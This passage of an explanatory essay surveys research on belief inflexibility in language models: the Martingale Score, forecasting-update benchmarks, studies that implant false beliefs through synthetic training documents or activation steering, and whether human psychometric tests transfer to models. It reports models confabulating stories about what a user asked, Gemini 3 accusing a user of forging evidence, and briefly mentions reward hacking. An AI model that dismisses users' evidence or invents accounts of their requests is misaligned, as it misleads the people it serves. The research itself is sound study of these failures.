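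Models more often change their conclusions too little when they have to work out for themselves that new information matters. The models tested in Belief-R rarely saw that the library might close, although some may just have been applying strict logic. In BeliefTrack, models failed to update more often the longer a tester waited to correct a piece of evidence. The household agents in *Seeing Isn't Believing* also made little use of what they had just observed.

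This division is rough, because the studies used different models, many of them small or old, and no study has compared all these tasks on the same model. It still suggests that a single flexibility score would be misleading. A model might drop a correct answer when a user expresses disapproval, yet keep a wrong one when the evidence against it is easy to overlook, and the two faults could cancel out in the average.

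Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy doesn't fit this pattern. He challenged the model openly and repeatedly with real evidence. Most of these models would have changed their answer in that situation, but Gemini 3 had already concluded that he was trying to trick it.

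## The Martingale Score: whether reasoning drifts towards the first opinion

DeReLab and the support-withdrawal tests need an official right answer after every new fact. Many questions people ask models, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month, don't have one yet. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs no right answers. It uses only the belief a model starts with and how that belief changes as the model reasons.

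### Why the next change should be unpredictable

Suppose the shopkeeper is 90% sure that the clerk steals and is about to count tonight's till. With the earlier figures, the count will match with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and a match would lower the belief to 75%. A mismatch has a probability of 0.64 and would raise it to 98.4%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

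0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.984 = 0.90

The belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but the possible fall is larger, so the expected change is zero. This must be true for a rational reasoner, because if the shopkeeper expected the count to raise the belief on average, they would already have grounds for being more than 90% sure. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

To turn the principle into a score, He and colleagues collect a model's beliefs about many questions at the start of its reasoning and again later. They then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

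change = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. It equals the covariance of the change in belief and the starting belief, divided by the variance of the starting belief. The covariance is the average of (change × starting belief) minus the average change times the average starting belief. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, both terms of the covariance are zero, so the slope is zero too.

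Here is the calculation for four questions:

| Starting belief | Later belief | Change | Starting belief minus its average (0.5) | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 0.07 and the squares of the fourth column add up to 0.20, so the score is 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35. Beliefs that started high rose and beliefs that started low fell, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

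### A belief that never moves scores zero

If the same four beliefs stay at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, every change is zero and so is the score. A model that ignores all evidence therefore gets the same score as a perfect reasoner. The proof shows only that rational updating implies a slope of zero, not the converse. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, likewise note that even a wrong belief that never changes satisfies the martingale condition itself.

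Self-sealing reasoning can therefore entrench a belief or leave it completely fixed, and only entrenchment raises the score. The shopkeeper who assumes after every match that the receipts were doctored stays at 90%, which adds nothing to the score. Gemini 3's supposed signs of forgery would instead have strengthened its belief that the year was 2024, which would raise the score. A tester can detect fixed beliefs by also reporting the average size of the belief changes on questions where the model has received evidence that should change its belief.

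The slope also fails to detect uniform drift. If all four beliefs rise by 0.1, the changes are perfectly predictable, but the slope is zero and the drift appears only in β₀. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) develops a theoretical model in which every departure from the martingale property takes one of three forms: drift towards one answer, reinforcement of an extreme prior, or tempering of it. The slope is suited to detecting the last two, which give it opposite signs.

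### What the score showed in six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 in three domains. The models forecast the answers to questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They also assessed contested opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against them, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned either in a chain of thought or in a debate with a copy of themselves. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step, so the score is based on the beliefs the models expressed.

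Six models, three domains and three kinds of instruction gave 54 chain-of-thought setups. The score was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 on ChangeMyView.

These slopes are per reasoning step, so the drift can build up. If beliefs drift away from 0.5 at the forecasting rate, a belief of 0.70 reaches 0.74 after five steps, compared with 0.83 at the ChangeMyView rate.

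For paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but that figure matches the average of the absolute values of their scores. With the minus signs kept, the average is 0.057. The three negative scores all come from setups in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, with no critical reflection. If the score measures entrenchment, this instruction should raise it. The table gives the average over the six models for each instruction.

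| Instruction | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Be critical of your prior opinion | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

The instruction had the expected effect in forecasting, almost no effect on ChangeMyView, and the opposite effect in paper review. This may be because a model told to take one side states an extreme opinion in its first step, which leaves little room to strengthen it. If so, some of the most one-sided reasoning would get the lowest scores.

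Debate seemed to help in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all 18 were positive, with an average of 0.143. However, comparing debate with chain of thought is risky because their steps don't contain the same amount of reasoning.

### Accuracy

He and colleagues checked the score against accuracy, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were known by then. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. In the chain-of-thought forecasting setups, a Martingale Score of 0 went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25. Even mild entrenchment, a Martingale Score of 0.04, went with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse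 than always forecasting 50%.

Drift could cause this. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to events that happen 60% of the time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. If its reasoning raises that probability to 83% without any new information, the expected score worsens to 0.29.

The analysis linking the Martingale Score to inaccuracy used the score's absolute value, so a strongly negative score counted the same as a strongly positive one. This doesn't matter for chain-of-thought forecasting, where all 18 scores were positive, but across all the setups the result links inaccuracy to predictable change in either direction. The analysis controlled for the model, domain, instruction and reasoning format. He and colleagues describe the result as causal, which is too strong a claim for a regression across setups. They also say they didn't demonstrate the link in paper review, where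 the outcome is a committee's decision and depends partly on luck.

### The judge's reading

The judges agreed fairly well. DeepSeek V3's ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.78 over almost 25,000 beliefs, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.76 and 0.75. Two people, who each rated the steps of about 20 problems, reached 0.88 and 0.72. He and colleagues conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain their results.

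Agreement between the judges can't rule out a bias they share, and the prompt gives some reason to suspect one. It called for the judge's own assessment as an independent observer, not the confidence the text expressed. An ideal observer's beliefs would form a martingale however one-sided the text was, because the observer would discount one-sided arguments. Zhou and colleagues prove a closely related result, that an accurate forecast of whether a chain of thought will end in the right answer has no predictable drift, even if further reasoning does harm. So the positive scores mean either that the text swayed the judge or that the judge reported the model's confidence instead of its own, and they measure the model only in the second case.

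The judge also saw all the steps at once, although it was meant to rate each one using only the reasoning up to that point. Suppose a perfect reasoner starts with a belief of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and each belief is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1, so the true slope is zero. If seeing the ending pulls the judge's rating of the first belief a quarter of the way towards the final one, the measured slope is 0.037, the same as the forecasting average. Nobody has shown that this happened, but showing the judge one step at a time would prevent it.

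Random errors push the slope the other way. If a judge happens to rate the first belief too high and the second correctly, the belief seems to fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the slope that a perfectly rational reasoner would get:

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

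For true beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is 0.05. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points then give a slope of −0.048, larger in size than the forecasting average. Claude Opus 4.8 first identified this bias when the researchers were using it to look for bugs. Their correction replaces the starting belief in the slope formula with the belief from one round earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. A simulated rational agent scored −0.035 without the correction and +0.002 with it.

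Random error therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden some entrenchment. But it does cast doubt on the slightly negative scores for debate in forecasting.

### When growing confidence is justified

Suppose a model first assigns a probability of 0.6 to true statements and 0.4 to false ones, then works through the problem and ends at 0.95 and 0.05. Its reasoning is excellent, but its score is 3.5, ten times that of the entrenched example. Any fault lies in the initial probabilities, which were less confident than the model's abilities justified. The zero-change argument averages over the reasoner's own probabilities, so it implies a slope of zero across real questions only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated.

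It is also uncertain what counts as the starting belief. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with their earlier answers kept in the context. Llama-3.1-8B's answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although it received no new information. A belief measured from a model's opening sentence may likewise be one the model would have moved away from anyway.

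On mathematics problems, sticking to a first answer is usually right. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reflections of eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks mostly confirmed an earlier answer instead of correcting it. Training on such reflections improved models mostly by making their first answers more accurate. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on a stable answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

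Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model had reached a correct answer and let it continue four times from each. It kept the answer all four times in 348 cases, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 90 of these points, they also inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when made to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the false hint. Here the model was right to return to its first opinion. The difference between the immediate and later answers also shows how much an expressed belief can depend on when a tester asks for it.

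The Martingale Score alone therefore doesn't show whether growing confidence is justified. Judging that requires known outcomes, which in forecasting suggest that the confidence was mostly unjustified.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, may reduce the drift. Of the six models, only DeepSeek R1 was trained mainly in this way to reason at length, and it showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. Its chain-of-thought scores on ChangeMyView averaged 0.051, compared with 0.112 for the other five. This fits with DeReLab, where extended thinking nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias gap. But He and colleagues say they did not study such models systematically, and one model isn't enough to show whether the result holds for today's much stronger ones.

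### News from outside

Their experiments also left out an important part of belief revision, responding to new information, because the models had only the material in the question and their own arguments to work with. EvolveCast, a benchmark from *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026), pairs 203 Metaculus questions with news headlines that appeared while the questions were open, for a total of 1,613 pairs. A model gives its confidence before and after seeing the headline, and the researchers compare the change with the change in the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

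The researchers tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their ordinary counterparts. The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the human forecast (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would give 33%. When the researchers asked directly which way the forecast should move, the best model agreed with people 49% of the time. The models were therefore better at judging the direction of the evidence than at turning it into a new number. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item.

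Yuan and colleagues describe the updates as inconsistent or too conservative, and the evidence for inconsistency is stronger. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the human forecast counted as a movement, so a model that sensibly stayed at 6 while the crowd moved by half a percentage point would count as wrong. The crowd had also read far more than one headline, so a smaller change by the model may have been reasonable. The researchers also put the human forecasts through a formula that turns a probability of 100% into 0.73, which makes the sizes of the changes hard to compare.

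How far a model moves also depends on who prepared the evidence. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, increasingly detailed briefings on 40 resolved questions. Briefings written by a model that knew the outcome, but had been told not to reveal it, raised the average probability given to the true outcome from 0.52 to 0.69. Briefings written without knowledge of the outcome raised it only to 0.57. The same models might therefore look responsive on the first set and stubborn on the second. Jenkins and Cardei can't tell whether hindsight slanted the first set or the second set was just weak.

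They also warn against comparing models by how much their forecasts change, because a forecast that starts close to the truth has little room to improve. The same limit applies to the Martingale Score. A belief of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so a model that starts with extreme opinions can't get a high score however entrenched it is.

### Newer models and too much change

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients or components in chemistry and biology problems, such as the best base, solvent and temperature for a reaction. In each round they chose a few experiments and then saw the results. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability each model assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

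The scores were negative at every step, the opposite of what He and colleagues had found. The models overreacted to new results, most of all after the first batch, when their beliefs moved about three times as far as in later rounds. This held even when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a meaningless puzzle. Beliefs inferred from the models' choice of experiments showed much the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the judge was merely responding to emphatic language.

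A second measure, which subtracts the drop in uncertainty from the total movement of the beliefs, led to the same conclusion. The difference should average zero for a rational reasoner, but it is also zero for a model whose beliefs never change. The correction for random error is also incomplete if the judge's mistakes about an option partly carry over from one round to the next. A rational model would then still seem to overreact slightly.

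The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. He et al. studied models debating themselves, while Akke et al. gave models new data in every round. A model could drift towards its first opinion when it gets no new evidence, yet abandon that opinion too readily after a few noisy results. No one has run both experiments on the same models.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that the same model can show either fault, depending on what is in its memory. They recorded web search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days while the questions were open, and later gave the results to models in chronological order. The table compares the changes in Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts with the changes in the market price, which the model had no access to.

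| What the model had from earlier rounds | Size of its changes relative to the market's | Changes in the market's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Its last forecast, its reasons and its notes | 0.76 | 59% |
| Its last forecast and reasons | 0.83 | 59% |
| All earlier search results, but no forecast | 0.91 | 49% |
| Nothing | 1.24 | 50% |

The model changed its forecast less than the market did when it could see its earlier forecast and notes, and more when it could see nothing from earlier rounds. This resembles the experiment in which Gemma 3 kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible. The market is an imperfect standard because traders often knew things that the searches had missed, but that can't explain the difference between the rows.

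Forecasts were slightly more accurate with notes than without any memory, so some resistance to change was useful, but it could also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank made its September decision, all four models in the main comparison kept lowering the probability of a rate rise and emphasizing softer inflation in their notes. The market moved towards a rise, and the bank raised rates.

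## Implanted false beliefs: tests on models known to be wrong

In the forecasting studies, researchers couldn't always tell whether a model that hardly changed its forecast was stubborn or sensibly cautious. They can avoid this problem by deliberately giving a model a false belief, which makes it a known positive, and checking whether a test detects that belief.

Delusion researchers get their known positives from clinics, where psychiatrists diagnose patients before anyone gives them the beads task or asks them about Jenny. Psychologists can therefore measure how often a test identifies people with delusions. Language models have no equivalent diagnosis, so if ten models pass a test of belief inflexibility, they may all be flexible, or the test may be unable to detect inflexibility. The earlier calculation about the passport question assumed that 10% of inflexible models would answer it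 correctly. Testers can measure that figure only on models already known to be inflexible.

To create test cases known to be wrong, researchers usually train a model on documents that assert a falsehood or alter its internal activity while it reads a prompt. They then know that the model is wrong, but not that it is inflexible. A model that drops its implanted belief when shown good evidence is behaving well, and a test of inflexibility should not classify it as inflexible.

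### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 falsehoods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. Nine were blatant, such as the claims that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler, such as the claim that Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane. The other ten were false accounts of recent events, five from before the model's training data ended and five from after.

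For each falsehood, another AI model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared the result with two quicker methods: giving the model the most convincing of 20 specially written prompts, and editing the part of the model that seemed to store the fact.

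Slocum and colleagues judged the depth of a belief by three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the belief in related tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes in 450°F should use that temperature when it programs a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: the belief survives scrutiny and argument.
- Internal representation: the model's internal activity looks the same for the falsehood as for things it really knows.

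Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the falsehoods in related tasks, but directly edited models rarely did. To test robustness, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the falsehood, but document-trained models usually kept it unless it was blatant.

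One implanted false belief was that Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion rights from its constitution, by 52% to 48%. Voters actually rejected the amendment. When told to answer from common sense, the prompted model gave the real result, while the document-trained model repeated the false result and margin.

Thinking for longer didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six of the falsehoods in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments). Its position changed partway through at most 10% of its chains of thought. One chain mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still ended in favor of 450°F.

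The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that label statements true or false based on the model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classed most of the falsehoods as true in both the prompted and the document-trained models. A stricter probe, trained to find whatever distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of them. It missed all the events from after the training data ended and three of the five from before. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have picked up on the style of the training documents.

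### Argument and evidence

An implanted belief that survives a debate is weaker evidence of inflexibility than it sounds. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent mostly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law at once, and the model correctly replied that a narrow win still counts. The model had also trained on 40,000 documents that supported its view, and the opponent offered little new evidence against them.

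When Slocum and colleagues pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted belief, the models often answered that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both the belief and the facts. This reply is the closest thing in the study to self-sealing reasoning, because it is so vague that it could reconcile the belief with almost anything. The researchers didn't report how often the models gave it.

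Detailed evidence worked much better than argument. When a web search returned a full account of the truth, belief in the falsehood dropped substantially. The same account had less effect when it came from a user. Similarly, Gemini 3 rejected information from Karpathy but accepted it from its search tool. However, when a Llama that had not been trained on the falsehood received a search result supporting it, the model shifted about as far toward the falsehood, despite starting with the correct belief. The models may therefore have believed whatever the search tool returned.

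Most of these models therefore held a false belief that evidence could correct. A tester who only argued with them, without giving them search results, would have wrongly called them inflexible.

### What can go wrong with a known positive

A model might only pretend to believe what it learned, so Slocum and colleagues compared the document-trained models with one told to pretend. That model kept up the pretense on ordinary questions, but often abandoned it when a wrong answer would have caused real harm. The document-trained models were much more likely to keep their subtler falsehoods and false accounts of older events.

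A belief can also appear in one kind of test but not another. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), document training reliably produced the intended belief in answers to direct questions, but often not in practical tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that document training didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn rewards).

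*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. On that view, a model is a known positive only for the kinds of behaviour in which the falsehood has already appeared.

The training can also leave clues unrelated to belief. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, because the training documents kept describing it as surprising. A test that relied on this clue would do very well on models with implanted beliefs but fail on a model that had reached a false belief by itself.

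Document training also requires a new model for every falsehood. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to accept any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model relied on the statement without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new statements, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.86 after training on 10,000 falsehoods. The original model often went along with the statements too, but it said where they came from, so those answers didn't count as belief.

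In one case, the trained model invented an authority for a falsehood and dismissed the truth as outdated, an excuse it could use against any older source. But it held its beliefs less firmly than models trained on documents about a single falsehood, and it conceded more often when a user pushed back. Rewarding it for never mentioning the prompt raised some of its scores, though Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught it not to mention the source.

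### A request that nobody made

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal activity of six open reasoning models (7 to 32 billion parameters) as they read a prompt, so that a topic absent from the prompt replaced the requested one. In one example, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone and the implanted topic was a quark. The model reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about one.

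Ou also told the six models to quote their request word for word. Across eight pairs of topics, they quoted the implanted topic in 47 of 48 cases.

Ou then added warnings to the prompt. Two models rarely finished a haiku, so the table covers the other four, with 96 haikus in each row.

| Warning | Implanted topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
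| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Re-read the request and check its subject | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| The user asked for [the true topic] | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

No warning restored the true topic in more than 4% of answers, and a warning that named that topic worked no better than a vague hint. Some models wrote about both topics.

### Stories and flat assertions

Ou examined how R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the implanted belief in 72 chains of thought it wrote after a warning. In 71% of them, it simply wrote that the implanted topic was the right one. In the other 29%, its output included a made-up story about the user. In one case, where the user had asked for a haiku about a quark and the implanted topic was an antibiotic, the model wrote that the user had asked for a quark "but then corrected themselves and said antibiotics".

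The stories became more common as the warnings became more explicit. They appeared in 2 of 24 chains (8%) after the vague warning, 8 of 24 (33%) after the instruction to re-read, and 11 of 24 (46%) after the warning that named the truth. These numbers are small, and the chains aren't fully independent because each topic pair supplied three of the 24 chains for each warning.

Only the stories are self-sealing in the strict sense, because they give a reason for dismissing the warning. If the user made a mistake or had a change of mind, that could explain away any number of further reminders. A flat assertion shows belief inflexibility but offers no such reason.

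Ou takes the increase as a sign of confabulation, the sincere making up of an explanation. A simpler reason may be that a warning that names a second topic gives the model something to explain, while "something is off" doesn't. If the model took the request to be about a quark, it could also sensibly read "the user asked for a cellphone" as a correction.

But the model should then have written about the cellphone. It sometimes treated the implanted topic as the correction and sometimes as the original request, but it wrote about that topic either way. Similarly, Mythos 5's invalid arguments about the software maintainer all supported continuing the attack.

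Ou also tried implanting instructions, such as to write in French or answer with a sonnet. When the user asked, "Are you sure that's what I asked?", the model defended the implanted instruction. When the user restated the real request, the model complied, but reasoned that the user had changed the request midway. It could then correct its output without giving up its false belief about what the user had said earlier. Ou reports only one example of each exchange, so we don't know how reliably this happens.

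Distinguishing a story from an assertion also takes judgement. An AI judge labelled the chains, and Ou separately labelled 24 of them. They agreed on 21, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the three chains they disagreed on, the model might have been misreading the warning rather than inventing something.

### A false belief or a misread word?

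Perhaps the intervention only damaged the model's perception of a word. If the model read "cellphone" as "quark", then it was accurately reporting what it had read when it quoted "quark", and its belief about the request was no more irrational than that of a person who misheard a word.

Ou's main control for this changed only a neutral instruction that came after the request and the warning, so the model could read "cellphone" normally in both. It still quoted the implanted topic in 7 of 8 cases.

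In another control, Ou left the model unaltered and asked for the wrong topic in the prompt's ordinary text, followed by the warning that named the other topic. R1-Qwen-7B switched to the topic in the warning in 6 of 8 cases, so it wasn't ignoring warnings in general. The same warning almost never worked against an implanted topic.

These controls make simple misreading unlikely, but they don't show that the model had a false belief. The intervention may have changed what the model was about to write without changing what it believed. Another of Ou's experiments fits this explanation. The model had to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, so the right answer was "Mary". With "Alice" implanted, the parts of the model that normally copy the name still focused on "Mary", but they produced "Alice". The model could do this without forming a belief about Alice.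 The same substitution could put "quark" into a haiku and a quotation.

The invented stories are harder to explain this way, because the model had to connect two topics and account for the conflict between them. They are the best evidence that something like a belief was involved, but they come from a minority of chains in one small model.

### How much the result can support

Ou, an independent researcher, worked alone and also checked the AI judge's labels, so a replication by another team would be very useful. The models tested are small and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. An ordinary chat model of similar size showed the effect only weakly in a few trials. This suggests that training for reasoning makes models more susceptible, but nobody knows which part of the training is responsible.

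Writing a haiku is also a low-stakes task, and a model might examine a conflict more carefully if it were booking a flight. The experiments with French and sonnets extend the result to other kinds of request, but not to more serious ones.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) offers partial support. It pushed models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activity, and some of the resulting chains of thought contained confabulations or didn't lead to the answer given. Hallucinations became more common as the push got stronger, so some of the bad reasoning may simply have been damage caused by the intervention.

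Models can occasionally detect such interference. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. Larger models might therefore resist Ou's intervention better, although 3.8% is still very low.

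It is also doubtful whether a state that a researcher forces on a model resembles a belief the model reached itself. Ou compares the stories to choice blindness, first shown in a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many people then explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen. This shows that people can defend a position they never took, but the experimenters only swapped a photograph, whereas a researcher who forces a state on a model alters the model itself.

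A belief that a model reached itself usually has some support. Gemini 3 had read a huge amount of text, none of it from 2025, whereas nothing in the haiku prompt supported the quark. Document-trained models are closer to Gemini 3, because their false belief also comes from their training text.

But the models with implanted beliefs lack Gemini 3's distrust. They shifted towards the truth when a user explained it in detail, while Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of faking the evidence. To reproduce Gemini 3's behavior more closely, researchers could train a model on documents that assert a falsehood and also claim that people often forge evidence against it. The model would then have both a false belief and a reason to dismiss contrary evidence, and a test for self-sealing reasoning should detect this.

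## Whether a test made for people keeps its meaning for models

Known positives can show whether a test detects self-sealing reasoning that researchers have deliberately created, but not what the same score means in an ordinary model. Psychologists can interpret a patient's BADE score because they have compared such scores with diagnoses, other tests and how firmly patients hold their delusions. Nobody has made those comparisons for language models.

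Evaluations of models often skip this step. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

### The case for transfer

The tests score behaviour against evidence, so they don't require models to share human biology. Under Bayes' rule, the fact that Jenny keeps thinking about presents counts against the exam explanation whether the reader is a student, a patient or a language model. A model that still rates the exam explanation at 7 has made a mistake, which we can call belief inflexibility without a theory of its cause.

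*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines bias in models as a systematic and reproducible departure from a right answer that a tester can compute. It tests a model on each item twice, with and without the feature that is supposed to cause the bias, and compares the model's two answers.

Much of the evidence against giving human tests to models comes from personality and attitude questionnaires, which have no right answers. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite. *GYROval* (2026) reports that scales worded in opposite directions correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, which tended to agree with both. This tendency to agree could also distort BADE ratings, but a tester would notice it there, because a model that rates every explanation highly is wrong about most of them.

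### The case against transfer

Scores on human tests got their meaning from people, and scores on delusion tests got theirs from clinical groups in particular. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

They argue that comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance:

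F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, y is the amount of it, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Subjects with the same amount of the trait should get the same spread of scores, whichever group they belong to. A patient and a model that are equally inflexible should therefore get similar EII scores. We already have reason to doubt that they would, since a model that answers 5 to everything gets a very poor EII score without being inflexible.

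Invariance wouldn't supply a diagnosis either, so there would still be no group of deluded models for a new one to resemble.

Models can also reproduce a human effect while making different mistakes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models 13 tasks from human psychology. In one, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Both people and models more often wrongly accepted a letter if it had appeared at a different distance. But the models also wrongly accepted 33% of other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024), which tested seven models, likewise found that most of their wrong answers to classic reasoning puzzles were not the ones people typically give.

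Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report the most worrying result in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods and give advice. The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as theory predicts, but they did not match the models' behaviour on these tasks, and some correlations with that behaviour were negative.

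The two cases mostly concern different claims. One claim is that a model kept an explanation that the evidence had refuted. This describes behaviour, so it applies to a model as well as to a person. Another is that the model reasons like a deluded patient, which takes its meaning from clinical work and can't be supported by any score on a human test. Testers usually want to make a claim between these two, that a model which resists evidence in one test will resist it elsewhere, which could be true but can only be shown by studies of models.

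### Familiar items and unstable answers

Psychologists have published their scenarios and the results they expect, and models may have been trained on both. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether this matters using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed in 83% of trials, or 39% if invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. The name may have hinted at what to do rather than made the model recall the experiment. Either way, a model that recognised the BADE task could imitate a textbook patient or a textbook healthy person.

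Changing a test's names and wording, such as turning Jenny into Peter and Christmas into a birthday, may not stop models from answering from memory. In a check of four models and two studies, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that such changes moved scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. The models may not have been relying on memory, or they may have remembered the material despite the paraphrase. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that paraphrase only deals with word-for-word recall and that detecting broader memorisation requires new material. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that a familiar task with new character names might still count as contaminated.

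The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. The models Jung and colleagues tested answered fairly consistently when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the options. In *CogBias*, the order of two options decided the choice in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by asking each question several times, so that every answer appears once in every position, and averaging the results. For a BADE item with four explanations, this would mean asking the same question four times.

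### What counts as one subject

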